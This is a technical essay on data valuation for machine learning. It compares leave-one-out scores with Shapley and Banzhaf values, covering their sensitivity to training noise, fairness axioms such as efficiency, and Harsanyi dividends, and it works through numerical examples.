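Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested how much a shared starting point helps when the order of the data still varies. They removed single images from small training sets and tested whether the loss on each test image changed by more than the noise. For a small network on three classes of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.331 with random starting points and 0.025 with a shared one. On CIFAR-10, the average fell only from 0.692 to 0.487. For a vision transformer, a larger model, the average on the digits was 0.786 even with a shared starting point. These p-values are best read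 as a relative measure of noise, since a well-calibrated test should average about 0.5 when removal has no effect.

### Rankings that change from run to run

Noise of this size can make a ranking meaningless. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, scored CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.001 for LOO, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, an alternative that gives every coalition equal weight. For both LOO and Shapley, fewer than 10% of the images in the top or bottom group stayed there in all five runs, whether the group was a small percentage of the images or half of them.

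The Shapley value did little better than LOO here, so averaging over coalitions does not by itself make a score reliable. The high correlation for Banzhaf shows that its rankings were repeatable, but they could still be inaccurate. Developers usually estimate Banzhaf and Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. If every run uses the same sample, any error it causes is repeated in each run and does not lower the correlation.

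### The safety margin

Wang and Jia explain the difference with a measure they call the safety margin. It applies to pairs of contributors whose data clearly differ in usefulness. They call i and j τ-distinguishable if adding i to a coalition that contains neither of them raises utility by at least τ more than adding j would, on average, at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest error in the utilities that could reverse or tie the ranking of such a pair. To measure the error, they square the changes to all 2ⁿ utilities, add them up and take the square root. Their formulas are

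$$\text{LOO: } \tau \qquad \text{Shapley: } \frac{\tau\,(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}} \qquad \text{Banzhaf: } \tau\, 2^{\,n/2-1}$$

For ten contributors, these come to 1, about 5.84 and 16 times τ. The proof omits a factor of √2, so the true margins are about 0.71, 4.13 and 11.3 times τ, but their ratios are unchanged. In the LOO case, if i's score exceeds j's by τ, then the model without j outperforms the model without i by τ. Lowering the better model's utility by τ/2 and raising the other's by τ/2 produces a tie, and together these changes are an error of size τ/√2, or about 0.71τ.

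The safety margin is a worst-case measure that assumes errors fall where they do the most damage, as if an adversary had chosen them. LOO has a low margin because its rankings depend on very few utilities, so small errors in those utilities can change the rankings. Wang and Jia acknowledge that a worst-case measure may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known. They chose it partly because the actual distribution of training noise is hard to derive even for a one-variable regression.

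The comparison also leaves out how much training each method needs. With ten contributors, the Shapley and Banzhaf margins require measuring all 1,024 utilities, while LOO needs only 11. Suppose the noise is independent and equally large for every coalition, and i's advantage over j is τ at every coalition size. A developer who used 1,024 training runs for LOO could repeat each of the 11 measurements about 93 times, reducing their noise by a factor of 9.6. LOO would then rank the pair more reliably than a Shapley value based on one training run per coalition, though still less reliably than Banzhaf. With only three contributors, Shapley and Banzhaf have the same margin, just 1.4 times that of LOO.

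### Why large coalitions give a weak signal

In practice, i's advantage over j is rarely the same at every coalition size. Kwon and Zou compared correctly labelled and mislabelled points in training sets of 200, after flipping a random 10% of the labels. Adding a correctly labelled point to a small coalition helped much more than adding a mislabelled one. The gap shrank as the coalitions grew, and above about 150 points the 95% confidence bands for the two groups overlapped in every dataset. LOO uses only coalitions of 199 points, where the gap had practically disappeared.

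Kwon and Zou also studied the signal-to-noise ratio, the average size of a point's marginal contribution divided by that contribution's standard deviation. The signal shrinks as coalitions grow because a model trained on many examples improves little with one more. With some measures of performance, the gain falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the coalition's size. In their experiments with 500 points, the ratio generally fell as coalitions grew. Their theorem about the noise covers only coalitions much smaller than the square root of the number of points, so the evidence about LOO comes from the experiments.

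The noise in this analysis comes from the choice of the other data points, not from randomness in training. LOO therefore has two separate problems with single records. The effect it measures is small, and randomness in training can hide it.

### Do these results apply to large contributors?

All these experiments scored single records, and removing a whole contributor usually has a larger effect. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let s be the standard deviation of the true scores among the contributors. The full model's accuracy enters every score equally, so it cannot affect their order. If the developer trains one model without each contributor, the expected correlation between two repetitions of the whole exercise is

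$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If σ is 0.3 and the true scores of single images vary by only 0.01 points, the correlation is about 0.001, similar to the figure for LOO in Wang and Jia's experiment. It rises to about 0.98 for contributors whose scores vary by 2 points. The near-random rankings of CIFAR-10 images are therefore weak evidence against using LOO to score a few hospitals or archives.

But even a large contributor can lack a clear score, as with A and B, whose data are duplicates. Many small contributors are also closer in size to a single record than to a hospital. According to Futurism's *Book Worms*, an expert witness for Meta argued that one book changed a language model's benchmark performance by less than 0.06%, "no different from noise". An effect that small could still be real, and a publisher's whole catalogue, scored as one contributor, could have a much larger effect.

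### Uncertainty that repeated training misses

Repeating the training on fixed data does not show how a score would change if a contributor supplied a different sample. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, consider a market in which each hospital supplies a random batch of 500 patient records per query. They draw new batches repeatedly, calculate the Shapley values for each draw, and report the mean and variance for each provider. In their small example, three providers score 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5 on the first draw and 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 on the second, so the second provider moves from last place to first. The third has the highest mean, 3.5 against 2.75 for the second, but its standard error is 1.0, which is larger than its lead. The same method works for leave-one-out scores, and if the developer also changes the seed with each draw, the variance includes training noise.

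An average can also hide part of a contributor's effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distribution of results across training runs with and without some of the data. In a small regression example, removing one point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A contributor with a LOO score near zero might still make results more consistent across runs. Developers can check for this by reporting the standard deviation across runs with and without each contributor.

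Other variation comes from the developer's choices. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, applied 12 ways of handling missing entries to nine datasets. The choice of method changed the rankings produced by LOO, Banzhaf and two approximations of the Shapley value. They propose publishing each set of data values with a card that records such choices. In federated learning, *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that clients' Shapley values depend on how the server combines their updates, even when the resulting models are about equally accurate.

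*FedRandom* (2026) treats the scores from different ways of combining updates as noisy samples of one true contribution and averages them. The average depends less on any single method, but it still depends on which methods the developer includes, and these are not interchangeable the way random seeds are. If the server will use only one method, the scores under that method are the relevant ones, and the others are more useful for checking how much the scores change with the method.

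### A checking procedure

1. Choose the utility, test set and data preparation before calculating any scores, and record them. Decide how small a score would still affect a payment or a licence.
2. Train the full model about ten times with different seeds to estimate σ. If σ is large compared with the smallest score that matters, try longer training or a larger test set first.
3. Use the formula for m to set the number of runs, then train that many models without each contributor. Share seeds within pairs if a trial shows that this helps. With independent seeds and many contributors, it is efficient to train the full model more often than the others, about √n times as often, because its error affects every score.
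4. Report each score with a 95% interval, which is roughly the score plus or minus two standard errors. With very few runs, use the wider limits of the t-distribution. With 22 contributors, about one interval would exclude zero by chance even if every true score were zero, so a developer looking for any nonzero score should use about three standard errors.
5. Do not rank contributors whose intervals overlap.

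With σ at 0.3 and ten runs of each model, each interval extends about 0.28 points on either side of the score. If A, B and C had measured scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 6.0, their intervals would be −0.18 to 0.38, −0.38 to 0.18 and 5.72 to 6.28. C would clearly rank first, and A and B should share second place.

When every model has the same number of independent runs, the overlap rule requires about twice the gap between two contributors' scores that a direct comparison would. If a payment depends on the order of two contributors whose intervals overlap, the developer can calculate an interval for the difference between their scores, using only the models trained without one or the other.

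## Which fairness axioms leave-one-out meets and which it fails

A leave-one-out score may be an unfair basis for payment even when it has no noise. Game theorists judge scoring methods by axioms, which are conditions a method must meet for every possible utility. The Shapley value is the only method that meets all four of these axioms: linearity, symmetry, null player and efficiency. Leave-one-out meets the first three but fails efficiency.

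### The four axioms

Linearity applies when a developer combines several measures of performance. If the combined utility is αv + βw, each contributor's score must be α times its score under v plus β times its score under w. Additivity is the special case of a plain sum. LOO is linear because it is a difference between two utilities:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_{\alpha v+\beta w}(i) = \alpha\,[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})] + \beta\,[w(N) - w(N \setminus \{i\})]$$

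In the earlier test set with equal numbers of city and rural cases, C's score of 6 is the average of its scores on the two kinds of case, 0 and 12.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give linearity little weight in federated learning because, they say, it assumes that contributions are additive and independent. This misreads the axiom, which is about adding utilities, not contributors. LOO and the Shapley value are both linear even when two contributors' data overlap completely, as A's and B's do.

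LOO meets the symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for interchangeable contributors. Contributors i and j are interchangeable if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither. Let S be everyone except i and j. Then the full coalition without j has the same utility as the full coalition without i. Removing either contributor from the full coalition therefore changes the utility by the same amount, so their LOO scores are equal.

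LOO meets the null player axiom, which requires a score of zero for a contributor who does not change the utility of any coalition they join. The LOO score is the change in utility when a contributor joins all the others, so it is zero for such a contributor.

Leave-one-out fails efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to v(N) when v(none) is zero. In the running example, the scores of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 6, which add up to 6, but v(N) is 18.

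The zeros that LOO gives A and B are consistent with the null player axiom, which requires useless data to score zero but allows useful data to score zero too.

### Leave-one-out as a semivalue

LOO is a semivalue, a score that weights marginal contributions only by coalition size. The general formula is

$$\psi_i = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} p_k\,\bar\Delta_i(k), \qquad p_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} p_k = 1$$

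Here Δ̄ᵢ(k) is contributor i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of k other contributors, and p_k is the weight on that size. With three contributors, k can be 0, 1 or 2. The Shapley value gives each size a weight of 1/3, while LOO gives them weights of 0, 0 and 1. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, A would score 12, the utility of its data alone.

Wang and Jia credit Dubey and colleagues (1981) with the theorem that any method meeting linearity, symmetry and a slightly stronger null player axiom is a weighted average of this kind. The stronger axiom, which *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* calls "dummy", requires a contributor who adds the same amount c to every coalition to score c. LOO meets this axiom, but doubling every LOO score would break it. No weight can be negative if the method also never gives a score below zero to a contributor who never lowers any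 coalition's utility. LOO meets this condition too.

Only one set of weights also satisfies efficiency. Suppose a model has a utility of 1 once at least k contributors have joined and 0 before that. Each contributor adds 1 when joining exactly k − 1 others and nothing otherwise, so each scores p_{k−1}, the weight on groups of that size, and the scores add up to n times that weight. Efficiency requires a total of 1, so the weight must be 1/n. This holds for every k from 1 to n, so all the weights must be 1/n, which are the Shapley weights. With three contributors, the LOO scores add up to 3 if the model needs all three, and to 0 if one or two are enough.

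The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue, as *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) notes. Kwon and Zou prove more generally that if two semivalues give the same total for every utility, they are the same semivalue. So once a developer chooses how the total should depend on the utility, at most one set of semivalue weights fits.

### A mistaken claim about uniqueness

A revised preprint of *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) states that LOO "does not satisfy natural properties we expect for equitable data valuation". It lists three such properties, the null player axiom, symmetry and additivity, but LOO meets all three. The paper also states that any method with all three must equal the Shapley value, up to a constant multiple.

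LOO is a counterexample to that proposition. It has all three properties, but its scores of 0, 0 and 6 are not a constant multiple of the Shapley values 5.5, 5.5 and 7. Every other semivalue that weights coalition sizes unequally is also a counterexample.

Ghorbani and Zou illustrate why LOO fails with a nearest-neighbour classifier whose training points all have exact copies, so that LOO gives every point zero. This is a real weakness, but the zero scores violate none of the three properties. The copies are interchangeable and have equal scores, as symmetry requires. Points that help the classifier are not null players, so the null player axiom does not apply to them.

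The proposition needs efficiency, or at least a weaker version such as a requirement that the scores always add up to the same fixed multiple of v(N). Shapley's 1953 list also had three axioms, which may explain the omission, but one of them covered both efficiency and null players. It required the scores of any group containing every non-null player to add up to the group's utility. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) lists efficiency separately, alongside symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Efficiency is also easy to overlook when a text builds it into its definitions. For example, the teaching notes *Cooperative Games* define a payoff vector as a division of the full coalition's entire value before introducing the fairness axioms.

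The published conference version of *Data Shapley* (2019) kept the claim that data Shapley is the only score that meets the three conditions. In the abstract, Ghorbani and Zou say only that it "uniquely satisfies several natural properties", which would be true if efficiency were one of them. But a blog summary of the paper lists the same three conditions and quotes its closing statement that data Shapley "uniquely satisfies three natural properties". Ghorbani repeats the claim in undated slides titled *Equitable Valuation of Data*. Kwon and Zou's later paper gives all four axioms and classes LOO as a semivalue. The error does not affect the experiments in the 2019 paper, which compare the two scores directly.

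The standard proof of the uniqueness theorem requires the axioms to hold for every conceivable utility, including many that no training run would produce. Neyman showed that they need to hold only for the game in question, the smaller games among subsets of its players, and any game formed by adding and subtracting these.

### Two other characterisations of the Shapley value

Economists have also derived the Shapley value from other sets of axioms, and in two of the best-known sets, efficiency is again the only axiom that LOO fails.

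Young (1985) replaced additivity and the null player axiom with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if contributor i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large under utility v as under utility w, then i's score must be at least as large under v. LOO meets it because i's LOO score is i's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others. So if a new training method makes C's data more useful to every coalition, C's score cannot fall.

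Myerson (1980) needed only efficiency and balanced contributions, an axiom about how much contributors affect one another's scores. As Béal, Deschamps and Solal (2014), in *Balanced collective contributions, the equal allocation of non-separable costs*, define it, i's score must change by the same amount when j leaves as j's score does when i leaves. For LOO, the effect of j's presence on i's score is

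$$\mathrm{LOO}_N(i) - \mathrm{LOO}_{N \setminus \{j\}}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(N \setminus \{j\}) + v(N \setminus \{i,j\})$$

Leave-one-out (LOO) meets the balanced contributions axiom, which requires that j's presence change i's score by the same amount as i's presence changes j's. Under LOO, both changes equal v(N) − v(N∖{i}) − v(N∖{j}) + v(N∖{i, j}), where v(S) is the value of the data from the contributors in S and N is the set of all contributors. If A and C are the only contributors, C's presence lowers A's score from 12 to 9, and A's presence lowers C's from 9 to 6, so each loses 3 points. Under the Shapley value, each loses 1.5.

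### What leave-one-out does fail

LOO can give a score of zero to contributors whose data are useful, as it does to A and B. The Shapley value cannot do this if extra data never lower the model's utility, because it gives every marginal contribution a positive weight. A contributor then scores zero only if their data add nothing to any coalition.

Two stricter axioms express this difference. They appear in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), and *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) restates them. One of them, strict desirability, requires contributor i to score strictly higher than contributor j if adding i to a coalition is never worse than adding j and is better for at least one coalition.

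For a counterexample, suppose A, B and D hold different data, with v(A) = 10, v(B) = 8 and v(D) = 10, and every larger coalition is worth 10. A alone is better than B alone, and A with D is as good as B with D, so A should score higher than B. But removing any one contributor leaves a pair worth 10, so all three have a LOO score of zero. Their Shapley values are about 3.67, 2.67 and 3.67.

Wang and Jia's formula for the difference between two contributors' semivalues shows why this happens. Let q_k be the weight on each single coalition of size k, which is p_k divided by the number of such coalitions that exclude a given contributor. Then

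$$\psi_i - \psi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \left(q_{|S|} + q_{|S|+1}\right)\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\right]$$

For LOO, every weight is zero except the one for coalitions of n − 1 contributors, so the only remaining term compares adding i with adding j to all the other contributors. LOO meets strict desirability when there are two contributors, because this is then the only comparison, but can fail it when there are three or more.

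*Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) says the Shapley value satisfies strict desirability because it counts marginal contributions to all coalitions. The formula shows that a semivalue can skip some coalition sizes and still meet the axiom, as long as it never gives zero weight to two consecutive sizes.

Strict monotonicity requires a positive weight on every coalition size. If some coalitions containing i become more valuable, none becomes less valuable, and coalitions without i stay the same, then i's score must rise, provided it was below the new utility of the full coalition. For example, if B cleans its data and v(B) rises from 8 to 9, with every other utility unchanged, B's Shapley value rises from 2.67 to 3. B's leave-one-out score stays at zero, so a payment based on it gives B no reason to clean its data.

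How serious these failures are depends partly on how strictly the axioms are worded. Filter and colleagues say they use weaker versions, but the formulas they print are the stronger ones. In the weaker version of strict desirability, an advantage that A has only when working alone does not count. LOO meets this version with three contributors but not with four. Suppose a fourth contributor, E, joins A, B and D. Each is worth 8 alone, B and D together are worth 9, and every other coalition of two or more is worth 10. A adds more to D than B does, and never adds less than B elsewhere, but all four LOO scores are zero.

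The weaker version of strict monotonicity requires i's score to rise only in cases where the full coalition's utility also rises. LOO always meets this version because the utility without i stays the same, so i's score rises by exactly as much as the full coalition's utility. LOO therefore rewards better data when it improves the final model.

### Two ways to make the scores add up

A developer could adjust the LOO scores to add up to v(N) without training more models. By the uniqueness theorem, any such adjustment must break linearity, symmetry or the null player axiom, unless it produces the Shapley value.

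One option is to multiply every score by v(N) and divide by the sum of the scores. In the running example the multiplier is 18/6 = 3, so C's score rises from 6 to 18 and A and B still receive nothing. C therefore gets all 12 points that LOO left uncredited. A score of 18 is hard to defend as a measure of C's contribution, because C's data never add more than 9 points to any coalition.

Proportional rescaling also loses linearity, as Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge for their Fair-Private score, which uses it. On the rural cases alone, the full model gains 16 points, and C receives all 16 because it has the only nonzero score. On the city and rural cases together, C receives 18. Linearity would require 18 to be the average of C's results on the two kinds of case, so C would have to receive 20 on the city cases, where removing its data does not reduce the model's gain.

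LOO scores can't be rescaled on the city cases alone. Removing any one contributor leaves the gain at 20 points, so all three scores are zero and the multiplier would be 20/0. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues dismiss a zero sum as an unlikely edge case, which is reasonable for their score because it also counts how well each client does alone. With LOO by itself, the sum is zero whenever no single contributor's removal makes the model worse.

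A negative sum is worse, because the multiplier then reverses the sign of every score. Suppose X's data are worth 13 alone, Y's are worth 9, and the two together are worth 10 because Y's data conflict with X's. Their LOO scores are 1 and −3. The multiplier is 10/(−2) = −5, so X receives −5 and Y, whose data made the model worse, receives 15. When the true sum is close to zero, training noise can determine both the size and the sign of the multiplier.

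The other option is to share the remainder equally:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) + \frac{1}{n}\Big(v(N) - \sum_{j} \mathrm{LOO}(j)\Big)$$

In the running example, the remainder is 12, so each contributor receives 4 more points, and the scores become 4, 4 and 10. This method is always defined, linear, symmetric and efficient, but it breaks the null player axiom. If E joined with useless data, the remainder would be split four ways and the scores would be 3, 3, 9 and 3, so E would receive as much as A or B.

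Accountants know this method as the equal allocation of non-separable costs. According to Béal and colleagues, the Tennessee Valley Authority used it in the 1930s to divide the shared costs of a system of dams. They also show that it satisfies a version of balanced contributions in which the average change in the remaining contributors' scores is the same whichever contributor leaves. If A leaves the running example, B's score rises from 4 to 10.5 and C's falls from 10 to 7.5, an average rise of 2. If C leaves, A's and B's scores each rise from 4 to 6, again an average of 2. The method fails Myerson's original axiom in this example because C's departure raises A's score by 2, while A's departure lowers C's by 2.5.

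| | LOO | Proportional rescaling | Equal sharing of the remainder | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B and C | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 18 | 4, 4, 10 | 5.5, 5.5, 7 |
| Linearity | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes, where defined | yes | yes |
| Null player | yes | yes, where defined | no | yes |
| Efficiency | no | yes, where defined | yes | yes |
| Strict desirability | no | no | no | yes |

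Neither adjustment restores strict desirability, because both give equal scores to contributors whose LOO scores are equal.

Béal and colleagues apply equal sharing to the European Union's REACH regulation, which requires companies that use the same chemical to share their data on its properties and settle the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. Under equal sharing, each company pays an equal part of the replacement cost of all the data that have only one owner, and each such owner receives the full cost of its own data. Under the Shapley value, the same rule covers all the data, and companies that own the same data split the payment.

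Suppose two studies would each cost €90,000 to replace. Companies A and B both own the first, C owns the second, and E owns neither. Under equal sharing, A, B and E each pay €22,500, and C receives €67,500. Under the Shapley value, E pays C €45,000, and A and B neither pay nor receive anything. Equal sharing charges A and B as much as a company that brought no data, because it gives no credit for a study that more than one company owns. One argument for equal sharing is that, in data-sharing problems of this kind, it coincides with the nucleolus, a standard solution in game theory that makes the least satisfied coalition as well off as possible.

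Equal sharing is also a counterexample to a claim by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues that no score can be linear, efficient and compatible with secure aggregation. They call a score compatible if it uses only the utilities of the empty coalition, the full coalition, each client alone, and each coalition with one client missing, and equal sharing meets this definition. Their claim does hold if the score must also meet the null player axiom and there are at least four clients. With three clients, no other coalitions exist, so the Shapley value meets all these conditions.

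### When efficiency matters

Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is not essential in machine learning. Doubling every Shapley value would break the axiom without changing the order of the contributors, and a developer needs only the order to find the worst data. Wang and Jia add that utility is often not directly related to money, so there may be no reason for the scores to sum to the total utility. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, also describe this requirement as sometimes less important.

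The argument is right that a ranking doesn't need efficiency, but that doesn't make every semivalue equally good for ranking contributors. Dropping efficiency allows different weights as well as different totals, and the weights can change the order. Suppose E adds useless data to the running example, and the developer can keep only two of the four contributors. The Shapley values of A, B, C and E are 5.5, 5.5, 7 and 0, so the developer keeps C and either A or B, and the model retains all 18 points. The LOO scores are 0, 0, 6 and 0, so the developer keeps C and has to choose among A, B and E at random, with a one in three chance of picking E and ending up with 9 points.

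The result reverses if C's data adds 3 points to any coalition, while A and B still hold identical data worth 12. The Shapley values of A, B and C are then 6, 6 and 3, so a developer who kept the top two would have A and B, worth 12. The LOO scores are 0, 0 and 3, so the developer would keep C and one of the others, worth 15. Tian and colleagues warn that Shapley values can lead a developer to select duplicated data in this way. Efficiency is therefore a poor reason to prefer either score for choosing data, and the developer would do better to test the coalitions they are considering.

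When scores are used to divide money, the payments must add up to the total being shared, but LOO scores can add up to too little or too much. At $1,000 a point, the model in the running example is worth $18,000. Payment by LOO score gives C $6,000 and leaves $12,000 unassigned. If two hospitals' records are useless apart but add 18 points together, each hospital has a LOO score of 18, and the developer owes $36,000 for a model worth $18,000. AIhub, a website about AI research, calls full distribution a natural requirement because contributors would expect to receive the whole benefit. That expectation is reasonable for a consortium that owns its model jointly. A developer who also pays for computing and staff might agree to share only part of the revenue, but the payments would still have to add up to the agreed amount.

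A fixed budget does not by itself justify the Shapley value, since a developer could scale almost any set of scores to fit. Scaling changes the total but not the proportions, which is why C received everything. The case for Shapley's proportions also rests on the other axioms, including linearity. Without linearity, a contributor's income can depend on bookkeeping. Under proportional rescaling, C has no defined share of the revenue if city customers pay into a separate account, but receives all of it if they pay into the same account as rural customers. Contributors who would object to that have a practical reason to want linearity, although Jaramillo Velez and colleagues regard it as a technical condition, not a matter of fairness.

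When the reward is a copy of the model, there is no fixed total to divide. Sim and colleagues study this case, giving each contributor a version of the model whose quality depends on their score. They replace efficiency with a weaker requirement that at least one contributor receive the full model. The top scorer gets it, and in the simplest version of their scheme, everyone else gets a model with utility proportional to their score. With Shapley values, C would receive the full 18-point model, and A and B would each receive one with 5.5/7 of that utility, or about 14.1 points. With LOO scores, A and B would receive models with zero utility, although each could train a 12-point model alone.

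## When leave-one-out equals, understates or overstates the Shapley value

LOO scores can add up to less than the model is worth, as they do for A, B and C, or to more, as they do for two hospitals whose records are useless apart. LOO tends to be lower than the Shapley value when contributors' data overlap, and higher when their data are useful only in combination.

### Splitting utility into dividends

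The Harsanyi dividend of a coalition, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of its utility that no smaller coalition explains. A single contributor's dividend is the utility of their data alone. For a larger coalition S, the dividend is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it:

$$d(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} d(T) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

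The second form gives the dividend directly from the utilities. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) credit it to Harsanyi in *Beyond Shapley Values*. Both forms take v(none) to be zero. A negative dividend for a pair means their data overlap, and a positive one means the data are worth more together than apart.

The running example has seven dividends:

| Coalition | Utility | Dividend | Shapley credit to each member | LOO credit to each member |
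|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| A, B | 12 | −12 | −6 | −12 |
| A, C | 18 | −3 | −1.5 | −3 |
| B, C | 18 | −3 | −1.5 | −3 |
| A, B, C | 18 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A and B hold the same data, so C's data overlap with each by the same 3 points. The dividends of AC and BC each subtract this overlap, so the dividend of ABC adds it back once. The positive dividend of ABC therefore does not mean that the three datasets reinforce one another.

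The utility of any coalition is the sum of the dividends inside it. When contributor i leaves the full coalition, every dividend that involves i disappears, so LOO credits i with all of them. The Shapley value credits i with an equal share of each:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) = \sum_{S \ni i} d(S) \qquad\qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{d(S)}{|S|}$$

A's LOO score is therefore 12 − 12 − 3 + 3 = 0, and its Shapley value is 12 − 6 − 1.5 + 1 = 5.5. C's LOO score is 9 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 6, and its Shapley value is 9 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 7.

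The equal split follows from the four axioms, as Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*. If a game has value 1 when every member of S is present and 0 otherwise, symmetry, efficiency and the null player axiom require that each member of S gets 1/|S| and everyone else gets 0. Any utility is a sum of such games, each multiplied by the dividend of its coalition, so additivity gives the formula.

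Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a wider family of scores that divide each dividend among the coalition's members in some proportion, equal or not. Every score in the family is efficient because each dividend is counted once. LOO is outside the family because it credits every member with the full dividend, so a pair's dividend is counted twice and a trio's three times. In the running example, the LOO scores sum to 33 − 2 × 18 + 3 × 3 = 6.

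Subtracting one formula from the other gives the gap between the two scores:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) - \phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \left(1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\right) d(S)$$

A contributor's own dividend drops out, so only the interactions with other contributors matter. The gap is −5.5 for A and −1 for C.

### The same gap, counted in departures

Dividends can also describe what happens when contributors leave. Let w(S) = v(N) − v(N without S) be the utility lost when the group S leaves. Game theorists call w the dual of v. The LOO score of i is w(i), the loss when i leaves alone. The Shapley value is the same in both games, because reversing every joining order turns arrivals into departures.

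In the running example, the losses are 0 for A, 0 for B, 6 for C, 9 for A and B together, 6 for C with either A or B, and 18 for all three. The dividends of these losses are 6 for C, 9 for AB, 3 for ABC and 0 for the rest. Splitting each dividend equally among the contributors in its group gives A 9/2 + 3/3 = 5.5 and C 6 + 3/3 = 7, which are again their Shapley values.

A contributor's Shapley value is therefore their LOO score plus an equal share of the extra loss (or saving) when several contributors leave together. Most of A's and B's value comes from the 9 points that are lost only if both leave. Whether a developer should care about those 9 points depends on how likely A and B are to leave together. Two resellers of one archive might well withdraw together if the archive's owner objected, but two unrelated suppliers probably would not.

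### When the two scores are equal

The two scores are equal when the amount each contributor adds to utility doesn't depend on who else is present. All dividends of groups of two or more contributors are then zero, and both scores equal the utility of the contributor's data alone. This could happen if the contributors supplied text in unrelated languages, the test set covered each language separately, and training on one language neither helped nor harmed the others.

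The LOO score and the Shapley value can be equal even when contributions don't add up, because positive and negative dividends can cancel. Suppose any one of three contributors is worth 10, any two are worth 16 and all three are worth 24. Each contributor adds 10 when joining first, 6 when joining second and 8 when joining third, so the LOO score and the Shapley value are both 8. If one contributor leaves for good, the remaining two each have a LOO score of 6 and a Shapley value of 8. Only additive utilities make the scores equal within every group. A pair's scores match only if its dividend is zero, and the same reasoning then applies to groups of three, four and so on.

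### Overlapping data

A utility is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a contributor never adds more to a coalition than to a smaller one inside it. The running example is submodular. A adds 12 to the empty coalition, 9 to C alone, and 0 to any coalition that contains B. C adds 9 to the empty coalition and 6 to any other.

Under a submodular utility, LOO never exceeds the Shapley value. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that a contributor's average marginal contribution cannot rise with coalition size. They match each coalition with every coalition formed by adding one more member. In each match, the contributor adds no more to the larger coalition than to the smaller one. Coalitions of the same size appear in equally many matches, so the average cannot be higher for the larger size. LOO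 is the average for the largest size, so none of the averages is lower, and the Shapley value is their mean.

The two scores are then equal only for a contributor who adds the same amount to every coalition. In a cluster model from Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber's *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), eight training points form four clusters of three, two, two and one, and each cluster contributes a utility u as long as at least one of its points remains. The point in the cluster of one has a LOO score and a Shapley value of u. The other seven have LOO scores of zero, but Shapley values of u/2 in the clusters of two and u/3 in the cluster of three.

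In this model, LOO can also distinguish between points that the Shapley value does not. If the test set contains each cluster in proportion to its size, a cluster's utility is proportional to its number of points. The Shapley value divides that utility equally among the cluster's points, so every point in the dataset gets the same value, as Brajovic and colleagues show. LOO still singles out the one point that no other point can replace.

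Returns can diminish even when contributors' data differ. Han and colleagues illustrate this with facility location, where each customer uses the best facility open to them, so the other facilities add nothing for that customer. A model would behave similarly if its performance on a test case depended only on the most relevant dataset available. Suppose three contributors' data would earn 10, 8 and 3 points alone on a case. Their LOO scores are 2, 0 and 0, because the best contributor gets credit only for its lead over the runner-up and removing either of the others changes nothing. Their Shapley values are 5.5, 3.5 and 1.

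LOO can understate a contributor's Shapley value so much that the two have opposite signs. In the earlier example of X and Y, whose data conflict, Y adds 9 points alone but removes 3 when added to X's data. Its LOO score is therefore −3, while its Shapley value is 3, the average of 9 and −3. A developer who already has X's data should use the LOO score and leave Y out.

A developer who expects diminishing returns can bound the Shapley value without computing it. The value lies between the utility of the contributor's data alone, which is the first of the averages, and the LOO score, which is the last. Finding both bounds takes one extra training run per contributor and puts A between 0 and 12 and C between 6 and 9. Comparing the bounds also partly tests the assumption, because a contributor who adds more to all the others than to an empty coalition cannot have diminishing returns.

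### Complementary data

A game is convex when every contributor adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. In a convex game, LOO is never below the Shapley value. The simplest example has v(A) = v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 10, as when one hospital holds scans and another holds the diagnoses for the same patients. The only nonzero dividend is the pair's, which is 10. LOO credits the full 10 to each hospital, while the Shapley value gives each 5.

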